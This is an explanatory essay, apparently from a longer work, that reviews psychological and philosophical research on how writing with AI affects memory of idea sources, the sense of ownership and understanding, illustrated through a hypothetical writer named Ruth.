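This explains how people can plagiarize without meaning to. In a method Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989, people take turns suggesting solutions to a problem. They later try to list only their own, but they also list some of the other people's. Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect used this method to study what happens when people work on someone else's idea in the meantime. Improving another person's idea once could triple the rate at which people later claimed it. Improving ideas twice could lead people to claim as many as 13 times the number. The effect persisted when the researchers offered money for avoiding these mistakes, and it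 grew with a longer delay.

*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) describes two further experiments. In the first, 27 students worked in groups to think of unusual uses for objects such as a brick. In the second, 29 students suggested improvements to their university and city. The students then thought of three ways to improve some of the group's ideas, either for themselves or for an older person. They imagined other ideas without changing them, and did nothing more with the rest. A week later they tried to list their own original ideas. The table shows what percentage of the ideas they listed were someone else's.

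| | Left alone | Imagined | Improved for oneself | Improved for an older person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 16% | 16% | 37% | 36% |
| University and city | 27% | 22% | 42% | 41% |

In these experiments, improving an idea for an older person had the same effect as improving it for oneself, so adapting ideas to their own lives can't be why people claim the ones they improve. Earlier experiments had ruled out two other explanations. People weren't more likely to claim an idea when they were told a panel had rated it highly. They also weren't more likely to claim one when they had only imagined somebody else's improvements to it, so the extra detail wasn't responsible.

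Perfect and Stark argue that the cause is the thinking involved in improving an idea, which is a lot like the thinking involved in having one. When people later remember this thinking, they take it as a sign that they came up with the idea, and they forget that they first heard it from someone else. Producing something helps people remember it, but here it also leads them to misremember where the idea came from.

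People who carefully revise an AI's draft could easily make the same mistake. Ruth only read the page. If she had noticed that boarding through every door makes no extra room on the bus, and had written a better reply to the objection about crowding, she would have understood that part of the page much better. But she would also have been more likely to believe later that she had thought of the objection herself.

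People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own ideas to someone else. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) had pairs of people take turns thinking of ideas and later asked them to recall either their own or their partner's. They were more likely to list their own ideas as their partner's than their partner's as their own. In an earlier experiment that Hollins and colleagues describe, this was true of ideas that nobody had worked on further, but once people had improved the ideas, they were more likely to claim their partner's. A general tendency to take credit can't explain both results, so what people do with an idea after hearing it seems to affect whether they claim it.

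### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people make similar mistakes after working with a chatbot. Their 184 participants produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then a sentence explaining each idea. In each step, they worked alone half of the time and took text from a chatbot the other half, which gave four combinations of who supplied the idea and who supplied the sentence.

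About a week later, participants took a memory test that hardly any of them had expected. They saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognized, they had to say whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI, and then do the same for the sentence itself.

Zindulka and colleagues report their main results as odds. Compared with ideas that people had both thought of and explained themselves, the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 86 percent lower when the AI explained a person's idea. They were 95 percent lower when a person explained the AI's idea. Suppose people are right about 90 percent of the ideas they developed alone. The odds are then 0.9/0.1 = 9. Cutting them by 86 percent leaves 1.26, and cutting them by 95 percent leaves 0.45. To turn odds back into a probability, we divide them by themselves plus one:

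$$\frac{1.26}{2.26} \approx 56\%, \qquad \frac{0.45}{1.45} \approx 31\%.$$

The actual starting point was a little higher than 90 percent. The table gives the accuracies that the researchers estimated with a statistical model.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Recognized the sentence | Named the idea's source | Named the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 98% | 92% | 92% |
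| Person | AI | 95% | 64% | 80% |
| AI | Person | 97% | 38% | 79% |
| AI | AI | 88% | 79% | 89% |

People nearly always recognized the sentences, but they had trouble remembering where the ideas came from, especially when one side had supplied the idea and the other had written the sentence. When they had explained the AI's idea themselves, they identified its source correctly only 38 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time, so something must have led them to believe that the AI's ideas were their own.

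Perfect and Stark's explanation fits this result well. To write a sentence about an AI's idea, people had to think about how it would work, and a week later they may have mistaken that thinking for having had the idea. Zindulka and colleagues suggest something similar, adding that an idea has no look or sound of its own, so people have little else to go on when they try to remember whose it was.

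The test's design probably contributed too. Participants saw the sentences but not the original ideas, and they may have assumed that whoever wrote a sentence also had the idea. That assumption is wrong only when the idea and the sentence came from different sources, which would help explain why people did fairly well when the AI had supplied both.

Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping AI use consistent, because people were more accurate when an idea and its sentence came from the same source. But if people assumed that the two sources matched, consistency may only have made their guesses right more often, without improving their memory. Using a second model to separate memory from guessing, the researchers estimated that people truly remembered the source of about 39 percent of the ideas they recognized and 62 percent of the sentences. When people guessed, they tended to credit themselves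 for ideas and the AI for sentences. These figures are averages over all four combinations of sources, so they can't show whether people remembered more when the work was consistent.

Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, on average by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. These are relative figures, so someone who got 60 percent of the ideas right would typically have guessed about 67 percent. People who thought they had done well at naming the sources of ideas were not reliably more accurate than people who thought they had done badly.

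In the hardest combination, where people had explained the AI's idea themselves, their average confidence about the idea's source was 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Someone who sincerely insists that an idea was theirs may therefore be mistaken.

### What this means for Ruth's answer

Ruth's own two reasons are most like the second row of the table, because she had the ideas and the AI put them into words. The likely mistake there is to give the AI too much credit. But she had believed in free buses for years, whereas the participants had invented their ideas minutes earlier, so she should recognize her reasons as her own more easily. The other nine points are most like the last row, and she would probably correctly credit most of them to the AI.

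Another reason Ruth may be better at this than the participants is that she had one conversation about one topic she cared about. The participants went through 40 ideas on unrelated topics in about 75 minutes, switching between working alone and using the chatbot, which would make it hard for anyone to keep track.

The experiment also compared working with AI only to working alone, not to working with another person. People who share ideas with each other confuse the sources too, so the AI Memory Gap may partly come from collaboration in general. Researchers would need to run the same test with human partners to find out whether AI makes it worse. Kim and colleagues provide a small hint that it might. In their travel-planning sessions, which involved only five pairs, indirect influence was more common between a person and an AI than between two people, who more often acknowledged each other's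 suggestions and settled on a decision. An explicit decision is probably easier to remember than an idea someone picked up from a draft without noticing.

Unlike the participants, Ruth can open the old chat and check. Zindulka and colleagues point out that journals and courts sometimes ask people to disclose their use of AI long after finishing the work, and a saved conversation would be much more reliable than memory. But people can disagree about what such a record means. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to review how students had used AI in an assignment. After seeing the same COTRACE analysis of one student's chat, one reviewer gave the work a score of 0 and the other left it at 100.

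## When a finished idea still feels like one's own

Ruth can check the old chat to see which points the AI supplied, but the number of them doesn't determine whether the page feels like hers. Someone else in her position might feel that even the two reasons they started with no longer sounded like their own.

### Where the feeling comes from

Pierce, Kostova and Dirks proposed, in research on organizations, that psychological ownership grows out of controlling something, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to personal goals in *Optimized but Unowned*. They argue that someone who writes her own goal does all three at once, because she chooses the words, learns why she prefers one goal to another and thinks about what matters to her, and that she does none of this if an AI writes the goal.

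Ruth chose the conclusion and can delete any sentence, but she didn't choose the objections or decide to concede the point about driving. She knows her own two reasons well but has read the rest only once. She has believed for years that buses should be free, but she has spent only a few minutes on the page. AI completion therefore removes most of a person's investment in the finished text and most of their intimate knowledge of it. They keep control over the text, but they have to use it deliberately.

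Ruth may also feel differently about the idea and the page. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) reports that people who write mainly to convey content see the ideas and planning as their main contribution, while people who write for style and voice want more control over the wording. Ruth's page is mainly about content, and the AI supplied most of it. But ownership may depend on more than who did most of the work. For *PEERPEN* (2026), Kim, Gong and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had tried an AI tool for writing supportive replies on mental health forums. Their sense of ownership also depended on whether the intention behind the message was theirs and whether they had the final say over its wording. Ruth has a fairly good claim to both.

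### An essay from the writer's own outline

*From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Ruth's situation. In it, 253 people wrote a short argumentative essay in three stages: an outline, a draft and a revision. One group worked without AI, a second had AI help with planning, and a third had AI help with revising. The fourth group wrote their own outlines, had the AI turn them into full drafts, and then revised those drafts.

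Afterward, the writers rated how strongly they agreed that the piece was truly theirs, and estimated how much of the text and how many of the ideas came from the AI. Human experts and AI models graded the essays using criteria adapted from IELTS, an English-language exam. The table gives the results reported in *From Planning to Revision*. The percentage ranges for planning and revising cover both groups.

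| AI helped with | Sense of ownership | Text credited to AI | Ideas credited to AI | Quality, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Highest | 2–4% | 2–4% | 5.69 |
| Planning | Slightly lower | 10–24% | 11–16% | 5.85 |
| Revising | Lower | 10–24% | 11–16% | 5.79 |
| Drafting | Lowest, down 1.65 points | 57% | 27% | 7.27 |

Writers credited the AI with more ideas when it worked from their own outline than when it helped them plan, which seems odd because planning is when people decide what to say. But a planning suggestion gets into the text only if the writer chooses to add it, and the people who got help with planning often ignored the AI's suggestions or found them redundant. An outline might say only that free buses help poorer riders, and to turn that into a paragraph the AI has to decide how they help, which example to use and what follows from it. Ruth's two reasons became eleven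 points in this way. The writer receives these additions inside finished sentences, so they stay unless she notices them and takes them out.

The writers' estimates may also be partly wrong. They found it hard to separate ideas from wording when the AI's prose was fluent. One wrote, "The ideas were mine, but what resulted was not." They may have credited the AI with some ideas that were already in their outlines. People who explained an AI's ideas made the opposite mistake a week later, often remembering those ideas as their own.

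The writers may have given the AI too little credit for the text. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training guide on using AI at work, reports that they changed the AI's drafts more than other people changed their own, but still kept about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences. Unless the writers added a lot of new text, the AI probably wrote more than 57 percent of the words.

The AI's drafts also raised the essays' scores by nearly 1.6 points out of 9, whereas help with planning or revising raised them by less than 0.2. The group that lost the most ownership was therefore the only one whose essays improved much. The writers had nothing at stake in these essays of 200 to 300 words, and Gero and colleagues measured ownership with a single question, so the size of the loss may be different for work that people care about.

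### Copying at work

Lee, Yin and colleagues gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management writing tasks from their own occupations, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Some wrote without AI, some collaborated with it, and some copied and pasted its answer. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

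Copying reduced people's sense of ownership by nearly 20 percent compared with writing by hand, and reduced their confidence in their abilities and how meaningful they found the work by nearly 10 percent. People who collaborated with the AI rated all three about the same as those who worked without it. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, the collaborators wrote a draft by hand before using AI to refine it. They had already made most of the decisions that Gero and colleagues' drafting group left to the AI.

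At first, people who copied rated their enjoyment and satisfaction up to 29 percent higher than those who wrote by hand. But on the second task, the people who had copied were 21 percent less satisfied with their work than those who had written by hand both times, and their confidence and sense of meaning were still lower. Yin concludes that going back to unaided work doesn't easily undo the damage. That is a lot to infer from a session of 20 to 30 minutes. People who have just handed in a polished AI answer may simply be disappointed by their own next attempt, and that could fade within hours.

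The drop in ownership itself is easier to believe because other researchers have found it too. In *Beyond Performance*, an experiment with 408 people, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) found that using AI reduced both ownership and meaning, though less among people who were satisfied with their jobs. A survey of 1,923 people, reported in The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026), linked reliance on AI to lower confidence and a weaker sense of owning one's ideas. The survey is weaker evidence, since people who already doubt their reasoning may rely on AI more.

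### Better goals, less action

Chi and colleagues looked at whether ownership affects what people do. They asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about the past year. About half then wrote three goals for themselves. The others retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written based on their descriptions of the year, so that both groups typed a similar amount. Two weeks later, 332 of the participants came back and reported what they had done.

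| | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Goal reflects what I truly want (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two goals | 73% | 47% |

Quality here means how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound a goal was. An AI model graded all the goals, and human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90. People remembered the AI's goals less accurately, but those goals also contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. The AI's goals felt no more like their own after two weeks.

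To find out whether low ownership caused the inaction, Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{total effect} = c' + a \times b.$$

Here $a$ is the effect of who wrote the goals on ownership, and $b$ is the effect of ownership on action when authorship is held constant. The remainder, $c'$, is the effect of authorship on action that doesn't run through ownership. The researchers estimated $a \times b$ at 0.41 and $c'$ at 0.84, so ownership accounted for about a third of the total effect. The estimate of $a \times b$ is rough, since the data are compatible with values from 0.02, almost no effect, to 0.81.

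Chi and colleagues measured ownership before anyone could act, so acting on a goal can't have made it feel more like the person's own. But whether people wanted the goal could have affected both how much it felt like theirs and whether they acted on it. The AI had to guess what each person wanted from only an account of their past year, written under instructions that did not mention goals. Suppose a woman wrote about a stressful house move and the AI told her to save $200 a month. If she didn't want that goal, it might not feel like hers, and she would ignore it for the same reason. The low ratings for "what I truly want" fit this explanation. The quality scores can't rule it out, because a specific, measurable goal can still be wrong for the person who receives it.

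These people handed over more than Ruth did, since they never told the AI what they wanted to achieve, while she had chosen her conclusion before she opened the chat window. A test closer to her case would have people name a rough goal, such as getting fitter, and let the AI fill in the details.

People with little general confidence in their abilities lost more of their sense of ownership than confident people did when the AI wrote their goals, and their resulting loss of commitment was about 55 percent larger. Chi and colleagues point out that less confident people are probably also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

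### Editing until it sounds right

Ruth could try to make the page hers by editing it. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested how well this works for personal writing such as wedding vows and apology letters. Their 81 participants wrote some pieces alone. For the other pieces, they gave an AI the details to include, then edited its draft to sound like them.

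The researchers compared the texts using a model that represents a writer's style as a long list of numbers. The similarity between two such lists, $u$ and $v$, is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is close to 1 when the styles nearly match. Editing moved the drafts toward the person's own style (*g* = 0.55) and away from the AI's (*g* = 0.41). Even so, the edited drafts remained much closer to the AI's style than to the person's (*g* = 1.43).

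The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the edited drafts just as representative of their style as the pieces they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit an AI draft than write alone the next time personal style mattered. Their edits included removing dashes, changing "cozy" to "comfortable" and adding religious language.

The measurements probably exaggerate how much of the AI's style remained. The samples of each person's own writing came from different tasks, and an apology will differ from wedding vows even when the same person writes both. The model may also detect habits that writers don't care about, so Baumler and colleagues are right not to treat the participants as simply mistaken. But people can clearly feel that a text sounds like them without having chosen most of its sentences.

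An AI can produce some of that feeling by imitating the writer. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote three texts in varying order: an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time. They felt less ownership of the texts written with AI, by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, although part of that difference could come from comparing an email with other kinds of writing. For half of the participants, the AI imitated a sample of their earlier writing. They felt more ownership than the other half, by 0.43 points, even though they used more of the AI's text, by about five percentage points.

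People usually feel less ownership of a text when AI contributes more to it. Gero and colleagues found this, and *Ai.llude* (2024) found a weak correlation of the same kind in story writing. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that people judge ownership partly by how familiar a text sounds, so a chatbot that had learned Ruth's style could make the passage on costs feel more like hers without her knowing any more about costs.

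### Signing without owning

Ruth put her name on the page when she sent it, but people often sign things that don't feel like theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, on using GPT-3 to write a personal postcard. People didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of text the AI had written, but they also tended not to name the AI as an author. Fine-tuning the AI on a person's own writing made no difference.

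The same thing happened when people believed a human ghostwriter had written the text. They were more willing to say the text belonged to a human ghostwriter than to an AI, but still left the ghostwriter's name off, so the gap between ownership and credit was larger with a human. They gave similar reasons in both cases. This suggests they were following familiar customs about ghostwriting rather than treating AI as a special case.

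Whether people put their names on a text is a poor measure of how much they feel they own it, because a signature can mean different things. A signature on a postcard mostly shows who sent it. Ruth's signature shows the council member that she supports free buses, which is true however little of the page she wrote. A student who signs an essay also claims to have done the work. Both experiments took place before journals began publishing rules on crediting AI, so people might answer differently now.

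The drop in ownership with postcards was small. Chi and colleagues put it at about *d* = 0.21, compared with 1.38 for the goals in their own experiment. People may care more about who wrote their plans for the year than who wrote their holiday greetings, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Writing a longer prompt

Draxler and colleagues also found that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. One way to have more influence is to write a longer prompt. For *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people wrote short stories alone or wrote prompts of set lengths for an AI to turn into stories. Longer prompts led to more ownership, apparently because people thought harder and added plot details. The benefit leveled off when the prompt was 75 to 100 percent as long as the story, so it was greatest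 when the AI had little left to complete.

A 2026 follow-up by Joshi and Vogel, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tried to get people to write more without forcing them. In one version of the chat window, people who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute. In another, they had to move a slider up and down repeatedly. For a prompt of $w$ words, the number of movements was

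$$225\left(1 - \frac{w}{150}\right),$$

so a 15-word prompt required about 203 movements and a 125-word prompt about 38.

The 29 participants typically wrote 15 words with an ordinary submit button, 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. With either the delay or the slider, they felt more ownership of the resulting stories, and the stories resembled their prompts more closely. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the difference could come from practice or familiarity with the task. The delay and the slider were also frustrating, and few people would choose a chatbot that made them move a slider 200 times.

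In a second experiment, with 30 people, the AI suggested ways to expand the prompt, for example by asking how two characters became friends. Prompts grew longer still, but ownership didn't increase further. Perhaps details people add at an AI's suggestion feel less like their own. That would fit the theory, because people invest less when the AI decides what to think about. Thirty people may also have been too few to reveal a small benefit.

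Ruth could apply this without a special chat window. Telling the AI why she would give up the point about driving would make the page feel more like her own than adding another sentence asking it to be persuasive.

### When feeling less ownership is fair

If Ruth doesn't feel that the passage on costs is hers, she is right, because she contributed only the request. Other people's low ratings look just as fair. Chi and colleagues' participants gave an average rating of 36 out of 100 for how far they had authored the AI's goals, which is high for people who had only retyped them. Some questionnaires make a low score almost inevitable. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) measures ownership partly with the item "I drafted this text," adapted from a study of postcards. Someone who disagrees because an AI wrote the draft is reporting a fact, and her answer shouldn't count as psychological harm.

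But people also respond to being told that AI was involved. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people saw identical slogans with or without a label saying that AI had made them. The label made the task seem slightly less meaningful and clearly reduced the effort people wanted to put in. None of them had worked with an AI, so they hadn't given up any control or work to one. Some of the drop in ownership in other experiments may likewise come from what people think of AI.

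An accurate feeling can still have bad effects. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 379 people write short essays or stories, some with ChatGPT producing the first draft. Those who used its drafts were less willing to take responsibility for problems such as false information. They had chosen a job offer that included the AI, so they may have been less concerned about such problems to begin with. If the effect is real, it matters to readers too, because a false claim in Ruth's page could mislead the council whether or not she feels responsible for it.

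The same people were willing to give up $0.85 of a $3 payment, more than a quarter of their pay, to have ChatGPT write the first draft. *Write the bad first draft yourself* also cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang with 453 professionals, in which access to a chatbot cut working time by 40 percent and raised the quality of the work by 18 percent. Weaker writers benefited most. For many texts, these benefits easily outweigh a weaker sense of ownership. A council member deciding about bus fares needs a clear page with the costs in it, and it matters little to her whether Ruth feels attached to the wording.

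Ownership matters more when someone still has to act on the text. Even an excellent exercise plan does no good if its owner ignores it, so Chi and colleagues' results are more worrying than a similar drop in ownership of an email would be. Ruth's page falls somewhere in between, because it can persuade people without her, but someone still has to answer the phone and argue for it.

### Does ownership go with understanding?

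Knowing something intimately is supposed to make it feel like one's own, so people who understand a text better should feel more ownership of it. Some averages fit this prediction. Among the students who wrote C programs, those using ChatGPT remembered less about their code than those using Google, and considered less of it theirs (45 percent, compared with 81 percent). Chi and colleagues' participants likewise felt less ownership of the goals they remembered less well.

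These comparisons show that ownership and memory both fall when an AI does more of the work, but not that the students who felt the most ownership understood their code best.

There are good reasons to expect that a person can feel ownership of an idea without understanding it, or the reverse. Ruth can feel strongly that the page is hers and still have no idea how a sales tax would affect poorer riders. An AI that imitated her style would strengthen that feeling without helping her work out the tax's effect. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, two developers questioned the AI about its code until they understood it, but they might reasonably have said that the code wasn't theirs. A lawyer can likewise understand every clause of a contract that someone else drafted.

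Researchers could test this by giving participants the same kind of AI help, asking how much the finished page feels like theirs, and then having them look for a flaw in its reasoning. If those who felt more ownership found the flaw more often, the feeling would be a useful sign of understanding. If they found it less often, perhaps because they had stopped looking for problems in work they considered their own, a strong sense of ownership would be a reason to check the page again.

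## Does it matter if the understanding is lost when the AI is taken away?

Most of the experiments tested people's memory or comprehension after the researchers had taken the AI away, but Ruth still has hers. When the caller asks what happens if a sales tax replaces the fares, she could type the question into the chat and read out the answer. It may seem harsh to say she doesn't understand her own argument just because she couldn't answer without the AI, which she may never have to do.

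### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) made the best-known philosophical case for treating tools as part of a person's thinking. They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to position it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant did the rotating, we would call it thinking, and that we should say the same of the button, since the only difference is that it lies outside the skull. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

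Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto, because his notebook explains his actions as her memory explains hers.

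Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga's memory also fails her when she is drunk or asleep, and nobody concludes that her beliefs have disappeared. Clark and Chalmers say it is enough that the information is generally there when the person needs it. They also say that taking a tool away makes someone less competent, just as removing part of the brain would.

If they are right, an unaided test is an odd way to find out what someone knows. A doctor who tested Otto without his notebook would learn a lot about his brain but could not reliably predict whether he can get to the museum. Rismanchian and colleagues treat students' supervised scores on ALEKS as the measure of lasting knowledge. Someone who accepts the extended mind argument could object that the students will usually have AI when they meet such problems later, so their unsupervised scores, which rose, matter more.

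### Does a chatbot qualify?

Clark and Chalmers did not think every convenient source of information belongs to the mind. They listed four features of Otto's notebook, though they weren't sure the last was necessary. The table compares the notebook with Ruth's chatbot and with the page she saved.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Ruth's chatbot | Ruth's saved page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | No | No |
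| The information is easy to get | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | She did | She did |
| The information is there because the person accepted it earlier | Yes | No | Partly |

Ruth has used the chatbot once for this argument, so it is more like a guidebook a tourist opens on one trip than like Otto's notebook. Someone who asks a chatbot before nearly every decision would be much closer to Otto. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their criteria, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them, but such people are more common now.

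A chatbot is usually easy to reach, but its user doesn't control it. New Scientist reported Clark's concern that people who extend their minds with generative AI make themselves vulnerable to losing it, for example in a power cut. The company can also change how the chatbot responds, which would be a little like editing Otto's notebook without his knowledge. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that companies owe users a justification when they restrict systems that people have come to think with.

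Automatic acceptance is the hardest condition for a chatbot to meet safely. Otto doesn't check his notebook, but chatbots make enough mistakes that users should check their answers. Margondai and colleagues conclude that an LLM used well is "consulted, not extended". Users who accept whatever a chatbot tells them would best meet Clark and Chalmers' condition, but that is close to cognitive surrender. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, because it allows for checking. It also covers dangers that a notebook doesn't pose, such as manipulation by the tool.

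Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he judged each fact when he wrote it down. Ruth never judged the answer about the sales tax, because that answer doesn't exist until she asks for it. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for AI that produces new content in the middle of a person's own creative work. Ruth's saved page is more like the notebook, since she read and accepted it. On a generous view, she might therefore believe the point about paratransit even after forgetting it. But the page doesn't mention the sales tax, so it can't give her a belief about that.

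These four features concern stored beliefs, whereas the Tetris argument is about a process. The case for counting a chatbot as part of someone's thinking is stronger under that argument. Ruth could ask about the sales tax, notice that the answer leaves out people who never ride the bus, and ask again. She and the chatbot might then be doing one piece of reasoning together, even though neither had the answer at the start. It wouldn't matter whether the chatbot understands anything, just as nobody thinks the Tetris button understands shapes.

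In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider who has to start such a process. They connected a GPT model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications and asked whether the store extended the model as the notebook extends Otto. They concluded that it did not, partly because a separate program triggered the searches, whereas Otto decides when to open his notebook. Ruth also decides when to ask. A writer whose assistant inserts an opinion at every pause has a weaker claim to be extending her own thinking.

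Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the extended mind argument to chatbots. As Adhikari summarizes it, AI systems can in principle be part of a person's thinking, but people need "extended cognitive hygiene", or good habits for deciding which thinking to hand over. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's thinking if it is "properly integrated" with what the brain knows, and he expects such integration to become common as AI becomes more personalized. Ruth has barely integrated the passage on costs with what she knows, so even Clark's view gives her little reason to claim that she understands it.

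### Understanding something and being told it

Philosophers who study understanding often compare people who understand something with people who know it only because somebody told them. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is. Hills accepts that Eleanor can now know that eating meat is wrong, and could even know why if her friend gave her the reason. But Hills argues that Eleanor wouldn't necessarily understand why, because understanding requires being able to reason with an explanation and apply it to similar cases.

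Hills lists six such abilities. The table applies them to the passage about Aubagne, where riders gained from free buses and large businesses paid the new tax. The last column is a guess at what Ruth could do without the chatbot, a week after reading the page once.

| Ability | Example | Can Ruth do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone's explanation | Follow the page's account of Aubagne | Yes |
| Explain it in her own words | Tell the caller why riders gained | Roughly, if she remembers it |
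| Get from the reason to the conclusion | Hear that businesses will pay and conclude that riders will gain | Probably |
| Get from a similar reason to its conclusion | Hear that shoppers will pay and conclude that poorer riders will gain less | Doubtful |
| Get from the conclusion to the reason | Hear that Aubagne's riders gained and say why | If she remembers it |
| Get from a similar conclusion to its reason | Hear that poorer riders elsewhere gained little and suggest that they are paying through another tax | Doubtful |

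Ruth probably does worst in the two rows about a similar case, which include the caller's question about the sales tax. She can't answer from memory there because nobody has told her the answer. Her problem is that she stopped after being given the AI's explanation, when she could gain the missing abilities by working through it.

Paulina Sliwa rejects Hills's distinction in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015). She argues that understanding why something is so is just knowing why, and that people can learn why from others. If so, Ruth may have understood the Aubagne example as soon as she read it. But the dispute makes little difference to the phone call, since she hasn't learned from anyone why a sales tax would be a problem.

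A defender of the extended mind could also accept Hills's whole list. With the chat open, Ruth and the chatbot together can do everything on it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto himself is best regarded as a system that includes his notebook, so they could likewise count the chatbot as part of Ruth and say that the abilities are hers. The two sides would then agree about what Ruth can do with and without the chatbot, but disagree about whether it is part of her.

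The facts still support Hills in one respect. Ruth can ask the chatbot about a sales tax only if she thinks of the problem or somebody raises it, as the caller did this time. If the council simply adopted a sales tax, she might never think to ask, and the chatbot would answer only the questions she put to it. Someone who understands the funding is more likely to notice the problem.

### Relying on colleagues

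People relied on work they couldn't check long before chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is often rational. Suppose Anna has good reason to think that Ben has good evidence for a claim. In Hardwig's view, she then has good reason to believe it too, even if she doesn't have Ben's evidence and couldn't understand it. If she insisted on working it out alone, she would often reach a worse conclusion.

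Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. No single author could have done the whole experiment. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or in such cases only the group knows. If knowing the result required each author to understand everything, nobody would know the result of a successful experiment.

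Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, also holds that an intellectually independent person can rely on others. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat independence as a matter of degree and count both figuring things out oneself and trusting others with good reason as part of it. Ruth could therefore say that she is the lead author of a small team and that her colleague is responsible for the funding.

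But if a human colleague, such as a transit planner, had written the section on costs, Ruth could put the caller through to her. The planner would know how she got the figures and which ones she doubted, and a serious mistake could harm her reputation. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to accept responsibility for the work and help resolve questions about any part of it. It doesn't allow chatbots to be authors because they can't accept that responsibility. Ruth's chatbot may defend the passage very well if she asks it to, but only Ruth has agreed to answer for the passage.

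For each part of the experiment, a team of physicists also usually includes someone who understands it and has examined it. Many transit planners understand how to pay for free buses, but none of them has looked at Ruth's page. Human teams fall short of this too, as when senior researchers sign papers they have barely read. Hardwig later emphasized, in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), that relying on colleagues means trusting their honesty as well as their competence.

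A chatbot could make up for some of this with a good record. If it had answered thousands of similar funding questions correctly, Ruth would have a good reason to believe its answer, and Hardwig's argument doesn't obviously require Ben to be human. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests and MRI scanners they don't fully understand. According to *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, this is safe because manufacturers and government bodies are responsible for making sure the equipment works. The important difference from Ruth's chatbot is that somebody has tested the scanner for the job the doctor is using it for, and is responsible if it fails.

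### Who stays in control

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard accepts that tools can extend people's thinking, within limits. In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, he says it is natural to assume that schools should improve what students can do unaided, which would leave technology only a supporting role. Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, describes Pritchard's answer, which combines the extended mind argument with the view that education should develop a student's "cognitive character". On this view, using technology need not conflict with the aims of education.

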